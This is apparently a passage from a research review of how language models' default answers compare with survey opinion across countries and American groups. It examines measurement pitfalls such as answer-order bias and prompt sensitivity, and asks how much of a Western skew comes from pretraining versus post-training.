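The numerator of the ratio adds the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten seeds with one fixed prompt to the standard deviation over the 30 versions of the instructions. The denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. If these are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75, the ratio is 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. When the ratio is above 1, asking the model once can't reliably distinguish it from the panel average.

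The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42 percent) and reached 5.56 in the worst case. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a shift comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Developer and size didn't predict reliability well. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was above 1 on two.

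The threshold is strict in that it adds the two noise terms, which is the worst case. If the terms were independent, the combined noise in the example would be $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.6^2}=0.67$ and the ratio 0.89. Averaging over many prompts would reduce the noise further.

More importantly, the "culture" in the denominator is the spread between models, not between human populations. If all 12 models gave an average answer near 9 on a ten-point scale and a country's average was 2, the denominator would be small and the ratio large, but the gap between the models and the country would still be obvious. So the result mainly counts against fine distinctions between models, such as a claim that one is more Swedish than another. The broad Western lean did replicate, since all ten models that received a position were in the self-expression half of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the lean partly to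 the test, which consisted of ten questions in English. Answers spread evenly across the options also have a position on the map, and measuring the lean from there would help show how much of it comes from the test.

The other two models had no position because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions. AceGPT-7B, which Saudi and Chinese developers adapted to Arabic, declined the one on national pride. AceGPT was the best model in the panel for testing whether training for an Arab audience moves a model towards Arab values, but its refusal left that untested. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad replaced the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, which put AceGPT near East Asia and Eastern Europe, but they don't endorse that position. Safety training probably explains such refusals,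 so the base versions might well answer, though any unusable replies they gave could still cluster on the same sensitive questions.

Other tests of post-trained models point the same way. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five large models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. It ranked the countries when it had to choose a side, but chose "no preference" for every pair when the scale included that option.

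Khan and colleagues mostly set the models to give their single most likely answer. This exaggerates instability, because a change from 0.51 to 0.49 in an answer's probability can flip the recorded result. In one test in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), the mean squared difference between Mistral's answers and the US averages was 0.188 when using only the most likely output, and 0.022 when sampling from the model's probabilities. Among the six countries in the study, the difference ranged from 0.009 between the US and the UK to 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Depending on the setting, the same model was either about as close to Americans as another Western country or much further from them than any two of the countries were from each other.

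The close match was also superficial. Libovický compared how answers to different questions correlate, such as whether respondents who want a larger role for religion also want mothers of young children to stay at home. On this measure, Mistral differed from Americans far more than any two of the human populations differed from each other.

### Which replies meet which objection

Averaging over answer orders corrects for a model's bias toward particular option letters and positions. A four-option question has only 24 orders, and the *QSTN* software can shuffle or reverse options automatically, so this takes little enough compute and effort to be routine. For an ordered scale, reversing the options in half of the samples, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* does, keeps them in sequence, which random shuffling would not. But averaging does not fix near-uniform answers, which it tends to expose,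 or sensitivity to wording.

Free-text answers avoid answer letters and option lists, and they are the best available test of whether near-uniform answers reflect the model or the format. Grief-Albert and colleagues tried both methods on the base version of Qwen3-14B. With answer letters, the model was about as far from human opinion as evenly spread answers would be. In the free-text interview format, its average Wasserstein distance from human opinion was 0.457, against 0.582 for evenly spread answers. At least for this model, the answer-letter format obscured some similarity to human opinion.

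Across three base models and seven settings, free-text answers beat an even spread across the options in 20 of 21 comparisons on this measure, but in only 11 of 21 on total variation distance, which ignores how close a wrong answer is to the right one. Part of the advantage could therefore come from a tendency to give moderate answers whatever the question. That tendency couldn't explain why the models' answers also differed between political and religious groups in roughly the way people's answers do. These were all American economic questions, though, and the result may not carry over to religion or family, because Khan and colleagues found that similarity on one or two cultural dimensions is a poor guide to the rest.

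For post-trained models, both *My Answer is C* (2024) and *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers are more robust to changes in the prompt than first-token probabilities. But an interviewer's wording can still shift the written answers, and the judge that sorts them makes errors.

A third approach is to compare two models under the same prompts and interpret only the difference. Bhatia and colleagues do this by putting the same 550 questions to a base model and to versions saved during its post-training. Format bias cancels out if it is the same in both models. The advantage of divided groups also cancels out if both models' answers are about equally spread out. This comparison can show that training moved a model's answers even if their exact starting point is unknown.

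Using identical prompts before and after adaptation cancels out response bias only if the bias is the same both times. Suppose a regional team asks a model about an ageing mother, and option A is that she should move in with her children. If adaptation reduces the model's bias towards the letter A from 0.20 to 0.05, support for taking her in appears to fall by 0.15, although no view has changed. Bias can realistically differ between versions of a model. In the test with "allow" and "forbid", the base Llama 2 models shifted 42 to 60 points in the wrong direction, while the chat versions of the same sizes showed no significant shift. Similarly, the differences that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw between base models largely disappeared once they averaged over answer orders. Identical prompts therefore need to be combined with averaging.

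### What a credible measurement should report

No single technique meets all the objections, but together they suggest what a study should report before it says whose values a base model resembles:

- The exact model version and the full prompts, including any label that makes the model continue as an assistant. The researchers should settle these before they see the results. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance.
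- Results averaged over answer orders, along with the size of the order effect. With free text, the judge's agreement with people takes the place of the order effect.
- The share of probability on valid answers, or of usable replies, for each question. Refusals and unusable replies should count as missing, not as stable or neutral answers.
- The score that evenly spread answers would get with each group, and the model's gain over it. A second baseline, such as the same moderate answer to every question, guards against the habit described above.
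- The variation across wordings and random seeds, next to the gap between the human populations that the study wants to tell apart. Libovický advises dozens of samples per question.
- A second measure of similarity and, ideally, a second way of getting answers. If a lean appears with letters but not in free text, the study should say so.

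## Which populations do base models resemble?

In early tests, pretrained models' answers differed between languages but hardly matched the answers of people who speak those languages. For each category of World Values Survey questions, Arora and colleagues ranked 13 countries by a model's scores in the local languages and by people's answers, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The 33 correlations, from three models and 11 categories, ranged from −0.38 to 0.50 and averaged about 0.07. On Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, the correlations ranged from −0.44 to 0.38. None of the correlations on either survey was statistically significant.

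With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate match in any single category. But most categories probably don't have a moderate match, because the average correlation would otherwise be well above 0.07.

The models' answers varied systematically between languages. Their scores on the World Values Survey questions differed significantly for 42 to 51 percent of country pairs, depending on the model. The models' answers also agreed more with each other than with the surveys. Of the 33 correlations between pairs of models, 13 were significant, and mBERT and XLM-R had a correlation of 0.83 on questions about security. This shared pattern may come from how common the answer words are in each language, which any model that learns those languages will also learn.

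The result also depended on how the scores were calculated. In the main analysis, which subtracts one answer word's score from the other's, XLM-R's correlation with the survey on religious values was −0.37. Using either word's score alone gave a correlation of 0.36 or 0.37.

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, tested three sizes of mT5, another multilingual pretrained model, on essentially the same items. The models' answers also correlated poorly with the surveys, although the models agreed with each other on about 80 percent of the questions. A model family can therefore give fairly stable answers that don't match any of the populations.

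Neither study used answer letters, so a bias towards the letter A can't explain the results. But the 13 countries don't include the US or the UK, so the studies couldn't have detected a lean towards American answers. They show only that a prompt in Greek or Bengali didn't make these models answer like Greeks or Bangladeshis.

### Moral norms in 55 countries

Researchers can compare an English-language model with many more countries by naming the country in the prompt. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, did this for 19 moral topics that the World Values Survey covered in 55 countries, and for eight topics from a 2013 Pew survey in 40 countries. For example, they compared how likely a model was to end "In Jordan getting a divorce is morally" with "good" and with "bad". They averaged the result over five such pairs of judgments.

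The three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, with 117 million to 774 million parameters, were base models, but the model they call GPT-3 was text-davinci-002, which Santurkar and colleagues list as post-trained. Its correlation of 0.41 with the World Values Survey, the highest in the study for a model without further training, is therefore not evidence about base models.

The results for the largest GPT-2 model depended on the wording of the prompt. The table gives the correlation between its scores and people's average ratings, across all combinations of topic and country:

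| Survey | No country named | "In [country] …" | "People in [country] believe …" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Values Survey | 0.23 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| Pew | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Naming the country didn't improve the match with the World Values Survey. A model can reach a positive correlation without distinguishing between countries, by rating theft below divorce everywhere, as most people do. On the Pew questions, naming the country improved the match considerably, though the extra words may also have changed how the model ranked the topics. With the third wording, the correlation with the World Values Survey was negative for all three sizes of GPT-2. For their main results, Ramezani and Xu used the wording that worked better, so those results are closer to a best case than a typical one.

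The models matched rich Western countries better than the rest, even in a comparison of equal numbers of countries. If GPT-2 mostly ignored the country's name, it probably matched Western countries better because its single ranking of the topics was closer to theirs. But the other countries also vary more. Ratings in Europe and North America correlate at 0.94, while the other group includes countries with very different religious traditions, so a single ranking can't fit all of them well.

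GPT-2's errors also suggest that it barely distinguished the countries. All three sizes underestimated how acceptable people in rich Western countries find homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage, and overestimated how acceptable people elsewhere find abortion and suicide. A model that gave every country a similar, middling rating would make errors of this kind.

When the prompt named no country, GPT-2's moral scores correlated at about 0.8 with the ratings of 234 English speakers recruited online. This correlation is weaker evidence of an English-speaking perspective than its size suggests, because many of the items concerned matters such as killing, on which nearly everyone agrees. The survey topics were much more contentious.

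Answer order did not affect the GPT-2 tests, because their prompts contained no answer options. However, a sentence that begins "In Jordan" is about Jordanian norms, so it mainly tests a model's cultural knowledge rather than its default values. Ramezani and Xu point out that this knowledge may come from Americans writing about other countries.

### GPT-3's "American accent"

Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, looked at defaults more directly by having GPT-3 summarize texts that express a clear value and checking whether the summaries kept it. They used DaVinci, which Santurkar and colleagues list as the base version of GPT-3. One of the prompts put "tl;dr:" after the text, which a base model can continue with a summary because internet users write that abbreviation before short summaries.

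The researchers, who came from several countries, chose laws, speeches and manifestos, many of them at odds with majority opinion in the US. They had GPT-3 summarise each text three to five times, and almost every batch included at least one summary with a changed value. GPT-3 generated warnings about lost liberties from a passage of Australian firearms law that puts public safety first, and an argument for limiting immigration from Angela Merkel's 2015 defence of admitting refugees. Summaries of other texts kept the original values, including those of a speech by the founder of the #MeToo movement and a manifesto by Indigenous Colombians, which the model mostly repeated.

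Johnson and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 may have an "American accent". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains the phrase as shorthand for the model's "normative centre of gravity".

The experiment can't establish a general lean like that. The same people chose the texts and judged the summaries, and they had no score comparing the summaries with American opinion. Some of the supporting figures are weak. On immigration, for example, they cite a survey in which only 32 percent of Americans said that immigration increases unemployment. The choice of texts also limits what the test can show. A garbled summary of a text arguing for strict gun control will often seem friendlier to guns, and therefore more American, even if the model merely failed at the task. The researchers do report that values often changed less when a text's author was American, which supports their reading, but the model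 also badly distorted a speech by Malcolm X.

### Where base models fall among Americans

Santurkar and colleagues made a much more detailed comparison, though only for the US. They compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew questions with those of 60 American groups, defined by traits such as income, education, age, religion and political ideology. The base models included OpenAI's ada and davinci and AI21 Labs' j1-grande and j1-jumbo, and ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. The prompts in this part of the study named no group, so the results reflect the models' default values.

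All the base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from similar snapshots of the internet, and so from similar pools of writers.

OpenAI's post-trained models were instead closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and tended to match non-religious people. Those traits partly fit the workers whose feedback OpenAI used in post-training, who were mostly young and college-educated. AI21 Labs' post-trained model stayed close to the base models' pattern, so post-training doesn't always produce this shift. None of the models was a good match for people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers.

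None of the models was a good match for the American public as a whole either. Each of the 60 groups had a higher opinion alignment score with the public than any model did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The group a model most resembled also changed with the topic. The post-trained models that generally looked liberal were closest to conservatives on religion. A description such as "low-income moderate" is therefore an average over many topics, and no model consistently answered like one kind of American.

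To check the effect of answer order, the researchers repeated the analysis with the answers to each question in a random order. The models appeared closest to much the same groups, but using only one random order per question doesn't remove the problem.

Suppose a model always picks A on a large set of questions with four ordered answers, and shuffling puts each answer first equally often. Its average alignment score would be 0.67 with a group that always gives one of the two middle answers, and 0.50 with a group that always gives one of the two extreme answers. So a model whose answers didn't depend on the questions at all would appear closer to people who avoid strong answers, who may well include political moderates.

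Averaging over many answer orders would remove this effect, but groups whose members are divided would still appear closer to the base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the groups supposedly closest to the models are those whose answers are most evenly spread: people with low incomes among the income groups, moderates among the ideological groups, and Protestants and Catholics among the religious groups. People over 65 and widowed people have the least evenly spread answers in their categories. A base model with no opinions would thus produce much the same ranking. It would probably also resemble the public less than any human group does, because even groups that disagree tend to share some lopsided answers.

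The base models may still have leaned towards lower-income Americans, but the published ranking is weak evidence that they did. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that response biases could also explain the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after post-training.

### Western without being rich or educated

If the ranking is even partly right, it complicates the WEIRD label. The label's five traits tend to occur together when researchers compare countries, since the US is more educated, industrialized and rich than Pakistan as well as more Western. Within the US, however, people can have some of these traits without the others. An American on a low income who left school at 16 belongs to a WEIRD society but is neither rich nor highly educated by its standards.

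All 60 groups in the study by Santurkar and colleagues were American, so it can show which Americans a model most resembles, but not whether the model is closer to Americans than to Pakistanis. A base model could be closer to the US than to Pakistan and, within the US, closer to a Protestant factory worker than to a university graduate. When asked about the ageing mother, such a model might recommend that she move in with her children more often than the graduate would, but still much less often than most Pakistanis would.

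Internet access gives one reason to expect this combination. According to figures that Johnson and colleagues collected, 86 percent of Americans with incomes below $30,000 were online, compared with more than 98 percent of those above $50,000. In Africa, about 29 percent of the whole population was online. Training on web text therefore excludes most Africans, but relatively few poor Americans, before anyone selects the data. However, not everyone online writes the pages that companies collect, and people with more education may write more of them.

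The best-known findings of a WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) skew come from chat models. Base models might already lean Western, with the lean towards educated and rich people added in post-training. The evidence on base models is too weak to confirm this, but the possibility is a reason to test separately how much a model's answers differ from those of people in other countries and which groups within a Western country they resemble.

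### Country comparisons and newer base models

Ryan and colleagues compared base models directly with national populations, using the international questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected. Before post-training, every model they studied agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans.

Base models may appear similar to Nigerians because the similarity score is higher for divided populations when a model's answers are close to even. If Nigerians are more divided than Americans on these questions, a model with no lean would appear more Nigerian. This explanation is simpler than a real Nigerian outlook, which would be surprising in models trained largely on English web text.

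Studies so far disagree about which population base models resemble. GPT-2's moral ratings fit rich Western countries somewhat better than others, a few of GPT-3's summaries seem American, and the base models in the cross-country comparison look closer to Nigeria than to the other country. The first two results don't rely on answer letters, but they depend on the prompt or on the researchers' judgment. The third is based on representative survey data but is vulnerable to the problem with even answers.

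All of these results are also old for this field. A limited literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares national surveys with the default answers of a recent base model, such as one from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo or Apertus (a Swiss open model) families. Such studies may exist, but recent work on countries often uses finished models. Nguyen and Ahmad included versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma in their cultural map but questioned them through a chat interface. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) covers 13 countries and seven languages with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, but it also uses finished models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

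Researchers have tested newer base models for other purposes. Bhatia and colleagues didn't compare their models with any national population, and Grief-Albert and colleagues compared theirs only with Americans. Ziaei's prompts described individual respondents, so the results don't show how the model answers by default.

It therefore remains unclear whether a current base model would answer more like Americans or Indonesians if the prompt named no country, and whether translating the prompt into Indonesian would change that. The old results are a poor guide because the GPT-2 models that Ramezani and Xu tested had fewer than a billion parameters and saw very little text in languages other than English, while Qwen3-32B was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A newer model might respond to a country's name or language far more than GPT-2 or mBERT did.

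## How much of the Western skew does post-training add?

The best-known evidence of a Western skew comes from finished models. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to a model they call only "GPT", and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then calculated how closely GPT's answers followed each country's averages across the survey. The similarity fell with a country's cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries with a distance measure. It also rose with income per person, with a correlation of 0.85.

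GPT's survey answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and the least similar populations included Ethiopia and Pakistan. But GPT was an outlier among the national populations on two of the statistical dimensions that summarize the survey, so even the most similar populations may not have been very similar. The team also asked GPT which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together, a task that doesn't involve opinions. WEIRD people tend to pair hair with beard, because they are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

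Atari and colleagues think the skew most likely comes from the training data ("WEIRD in, WEIRD out"), though they add that human feedback may matter too. Their prompts were direct instructions and some of their initial trials used ChatGPT, so the "GPT" they tested was very probably a post-trained model rather than a base model.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map using its ten survey questions. All five were nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, for example, was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models had similar scores for self-expression values but varied on the traditional–secular axis. The oldest model, which the researchers call GPT-3, was near the world average on that axis, while GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular.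 The researchers suggest that human feedback may have caused this difference.

The "GPT-3" here was text-davinci-002, the same post-trained model that Ramezani and Xu used, so the result does not compare a model before and after post-training. The researchers also used only one prompt wording for it, and Nguyen and Ahmad found that a change of wording can move a model a long way on this map.

A model with a Western default can still answer differently when prompted. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, the distance between its answers and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The same instruction for Finland raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's answers were therefore closer to those of Finns by default than when it was told to answer as a Finn, which suggests that the default doesn't come from an accurate picture of Finland.

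The newest of these studies, *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026), looks at everyday choices instead of survey answers. It has 304 questions about food, family and leisure, each with four options that are normal in four different places, drawn from 12 places in all. The prompt didn't say where the user lived. After correcting for how often each place's options appeared, British options made up 18.2 percent of the models' choices and American ones 17.0 percent, while Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian options made up 3.0 percent each. An even split would have given each place 8.3 percent. All six models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Llama 3.3 70B, had already been post-trained.

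The lean is towards Britain and the US more than towards the West in general, since options from China and South Korea were both chosen more often than those from Spain or Greece. The study also has no human baseline. If some of the British and American options are popular worldwide, people from all 12 places might favour them too, and 8.3 percent would be the wrong standard.

### What a finished model leaves open

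Suppose $L$ is a model's lean on some measure, such as how much closer its answers are to Americans' than to Jordanians'. Then

$$L_{\text{final}}=L_{\text{base}}+\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the change during post-training. A test of the finished model gives only the left-hand side. A final lean of 5 could be a base lean of 5 that post-training left alone, or a base lean of 0 to which it added 5. It could also be a base lean of 8 that post-training reduced by 3, in which case the developers' methods would be helping.

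Arora, Saraogi and colleagues argue that the same pattern in six models from different developers points to the training data. However, the developers may share post-training material as well as web text. Many instruction datasets contain answers written by ChatGPT or GPT-4, and any skew in those answers could spread to models from several companies. The shared pattern could therefore come from either web text or post-training.

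### Llama 2 and Mistral before and after tuning

Ryan and colleagues made the most direct comparison with national populations. They took two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and four chat models that developers had built on them, along with the intermediate versions that were available. They then selected the 245 questions that pollsters had asked in all seven of the US, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. For each country $c$, they calculated the model's similarity $S$ to that country and subtracted it from the similarity to the US:

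$$G_c=S_{\text{US}}-S_c$$

A positive gap means that the model is closer to Americans. For Llama 2 and the chat model that Meta made from it, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Country | Base model | Chat model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

The other chat models showed similar trends. The gaps for Germany and Australia didn't change significantly, so relative to Jordan, China and Nigeria, the models seem to have moved towards a group of countries and not just the US.

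Taken at face value, post-training accounts for about 93 percent of Llama 2 Chat's gap with Jordan and 55 percent of its gap with China. These percentages don't show how much more American the model became, because $G_c$ can grow without the model becoming more American at all. Suppose 60 percent of Americans and 20 percent of Jordanians answer yes to a question. A base model that answers yes half the time is 10 points from the Americans and 30 from the Jordanians, a gap of 20 points. If the tuned model answers yes 85 percent of the time, it is 25 points from the Americans and 65 from the Jordanians. The model is now further from both populations, but the gap has doubled to 40 points.

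The starting values are also doubtful, since the base model may appear close to Nigeria only because its answers are nearly even. Post-training usually makes answers less even, so comparing the two columns doesn't cancel out this bias. The small base gap for Jordan may mean that Llama 2 had no lean, or that it had one that didn't show up in its answer letters.

If the shift is real despite these problems, American annotators can't be its direct cause in three of the four chat models. Meta used human feedback for Llama 2 Chat, but the preference data for the other three came from GPT-4's judgments. The shift in those three may come from GPT-4's own leanings or from the supervised fine-tuning data, which were mostly in English and partly written by other chat models.

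A second experiment in the same paper separates opinions about a country from the opinions of people who live there. The developers of Starling, one of the chat models, published its reward model, which Ryan and colleagues used to score answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with each of 181 countries as the answer. The resulting ranking of countries closely matched American opinion, with correlations of 0.93 for a 2017 Gallup poll and 0.85 for one from 2023.

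Training against this reward model didn't pass on the ranking. When the researchers ranked countries by the probability each chat model assigned to the same answers, the models built on Mistral gave much the same ranking as Mistral, and those built on Llama 2 gave one similar to Llama 2's. The reward model apparently had little effect on a subject that seldom came up in training. So post-training can shift a model's survey answers while leaving its attitudes on other topics close to what they were after pretraining.

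The comparison uses models that others had released, so it can't show which part of the training caused a change. Researchers can find this out by training the models themselves.

### What fine-tuning data do to a stance

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on two common instruction datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers. Neither dataset is meant to teach values. They asked each model their 550 value questions at several points during training.

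The models' stances changed early, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama 3 model's average probability of a neutral response on immigration by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9 percent of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but it raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

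The datasets explain the difference. The researchers found the examples in each that resembled their questions and had GPT-4o classify those too. In WildChat, 72.3 percent were neutral, whereas in Alpaca 67 percent were supportive. GPT-3.5 wrote many of the WildChat answers, and their neutrality fits its tendency to decline to take sides.

These shifts aren't evidence that post-training moved the models toward a particular culture's values. Refusing to take sides isn't specific to any country, and the support in Alpaca ran across the topics and may be general agreeableness, a known tendency of synthetic instruction data. An agreeable model asked about immigration, abortion or climate action will tend to endorse them, which makes it look liberal and Western on a survey. The same habit might make it look traditional if the questions were about respect for elders or national pride. Post-training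 can add an apparent Western skew in this way even when the data contains no Western opinions.

The team then applied preference optimization, using two standard datasets and three algorithms: proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO), and SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no reference model. They conclude that this stage causes minimal change because the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets usually express similar values and differ mainly in style. That conclusion is a little too strong for their figures. On climate change, the probability of support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than training on Alpaca had shifted the stance on immigration. On abortion, it rose by between 0.05 and 0.11. Training on standard preference data seems to change stances less than training on WildChat did, but the change isn't always negligible.

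To test whether the algorithms could do more, the team had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama 3 model's support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO's penalty kept the model close to its starting point. DPO moved the model less when the opposing answers were preferred, because the model already gave them a low probability. Preference optimization can thus change a model's values, but it needs data in which the paired answers express clearly different values.

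Ziaei also found that a difference between WEIRD and other countries first appeared during supervised fine-tuning, but this difference was in how varied a model's simulated respondents were, not in the model's default values.

### Cultural norms against personal preferences

The effect of instruction tuning varies by model family. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents models with situations in which someone's wishes conflict with a local custom. For example, guests at a meal in India are expected to wait for the host, but one wants to start while the food is hot. The model chooses between following the norm and allowing the preference. This choice is relevant to the WEIRD label because more individualistic societies tend to give personal choice more weight.

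The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B allowed personal preferences considerably more often than its base version did, and the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 4B slightly more often than its own base. DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B shifted towards the cultural norm instead, with the largest shift in Mistral. The instruction-tuned Mistral allowed the preference in fewer than 1 percent of cases, compared with about a third for Llama.

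The four models did not all move in Llama's direction, as we would expect if post-training simply added Western individualism. Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' documentation. Meta says it trained Llama with human feedback to be helpful and safe, which might teach a model to respect what a user wants, while Mistral's developers present their model mainly as a demonstration of fine-tuning. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation across a few models.

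Part of the shift may not concern values. The researchers randomized the order of the two options, so a model that ignored their content would choose each about half the time. If a base model starts out like this, learning to read the question will move its answers towards one option. The situations also name a country, so the results describe how a model treats local customs, which may differ from its default values. Mistral's answers might reflect a general caution about breaking rules.

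Both this study and the one by Ryan and colleagues included Mistral 7B, with apparently opposite results. Its tuned versions moved towards Americans on surveys in Ryan and colleagues' study, but towards local norms in this one. The studies used different tuned versions and different tasks, but a single number for how "Western" post-training makes a model would still hide this kind of difference.

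### Base models on political tests

Researchers studying political leanings have faced the same question about pretraining and post-training for longer. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. A left–right score raises the same problem of interpretation as a measure of cultural distance, though the two measure different things.

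The chat models scored left of centre on most of the tests. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. The base models scored very close to the centre, but their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers, so the comparison does not establish that post-training creates the political lean.

Rozado calls the base model results inconclusive because the tests worked poorly on those models. On average, 42 percent of their responses were invalid, compared with 11 percent for the chat models. Another language model assigned the responses to the tests' answer options, and in a sample from the base models, its assignments matched Rozado's own reading only 56 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the chat models.

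If only 40 percent of a base model's recorded answers reflected its real tendency and the rest were random, a true lean of −4 would appear as about −1.6, because random answers score near the centre. That lean would still be visible. The result is therefore some evidence that base models don't lean as strongly as the chat models, unless even fewer of the answers were meaningful, but it provides little evidence about a lean a quarter as strong.

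Base models may well lean faintly left. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), they again scored near the centre on political orientation tests, but three other methods indicated "a very mild left-leaning bias". The report suggests incoherent answers to the test questions may explain the discrepancy.

A score near the centre is also ambiguous, because it can come from moderate answers to every question or from strong answers on both sides that cancel out. Rozado thinks the base models gave strong answers that cancelled out. One would expect this from a model that can write as many kinds of people.

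### Does post-training create a lean or sharpen one?

These results leave three explanations for a lean in a finished model. Post-training may have created it or sharpened a faint preference in the base model. Or the lean may have already been there and become visible only when the model learned to answer questions. Rozado raises the last possibility, noting that a political lean from the pretraining data could emerge after fine-tuning even if the fine-tuning data were politically neutral.

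Sharpening has a simple mathematical form. Take the base model's probabilities $p_i$ for the answers to a question, raise each to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1, and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose a base model assigns probability 0.40 to supporting a policy, 0.35 to being neutral and 0.25 to opposing it. Raising each probability to the power $\alpha=4$ and renormalizing gives about 0.58, 0.34 and 0.09. The slight preference for support becomes a clear one, although the model has received no new information about the policy. In a comparison with national surveys, this could look like a large cultural shift.

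But sharpening can't change how the answers rank by probability, so its role can be tested. One could estimate the base model's probabilities, find the $\alpha$ that best fits the tuned model, and see what remains unexplained. If the tuned model in the example were neutral 80 percent of the time, no value of $\alpha$ would produce that, because support started out more likely. The base probabilities would have to be averaged over different orderings of the options or come from free text. Otherwise, the calculation would sharpen the model's bias towards the letter A.

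The experiment by Bhatia and colleagues gives a partial answer. Training the same base model on WildChat shifted the balance on immigration towards neutral responses, while training it on Alpaca shifted the balance towards support. Sharpening can only move the balance between two stances away from an even split, so it can probably explain at most one of these shifts, and the dataset must have caused the other. This isn't proof, because the probabilities are averages over many questions, but it is the best evidence so far that ordinary instruction data can do more than strengthen a base model's preferences on a topic.

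The results from Llama 2 and Mistral are harder to interpret. Different datasets moved the two base models in the same direction, which could mean that both models already had a hidden Western lean. It could also mean that the datasets shared a lean, which is plausible given how much of the material came from OpenAI's models. Santurkar and colleagues saw a shift from low-income moderates to educated liberals, which looks like a change of direction rather than a sharpening of an existing lean, but this result depends on the unreliable rankings of American groups.

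Telling a hidden lean from a new one takes a control that none of these studies included. Researchers could fine-tune the base model only to answer survey-style questions clearly, using material with no bearing on values, such as arithmetic or the dates of historical events. They would then compare it with national surveys, next to copies of the same base that had gone through ordinary post-training. The explanations predict different outcomes:

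| Source of the final lean | After format training only | After ordinary post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The base model, hidden by the question format | Nearly the full lean appears | Similar lean for most datasets |
| The base model, sharpened later | A faint lean | Same direction, but stronger |
| The post-training data | Little or no lean | Direction depends on the dataset |

A neutral set of training examples is hard to make. Even arithmetic answers have a tone, and if a chat model writes them, they may carry some of its character. Using answers written by people would help, as would repeating the training with several sets of examples.

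The experiment would also need several base models, each combined with several post-training datasets. If models with the same base end up alike whatever the dataset, the lean comes mainly from pretraining, but if similarity depends on the dataset instead, it comes mainly from post-training. Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models on two datasets, and their released code could serve as a starting point, although they measured stances rather than closeness to countries. Using instruction data from outside the English-speaking world for one of the datasets could show whether a Western lean survives when the post-training material has none.

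A national team that fine-tunes a foreign base model would need different precautions under each of the three explanations. If the lean comes from post-training data, the team can largely avoid it by writing its own examples instead of borrowing answers from an American chatbot. If the lean was hidden in the base model, even locally written examples on neutral subjects would bring it out, and the team would need examples that address values directly.

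## Where do the defaults come from, and do they differ between developers?

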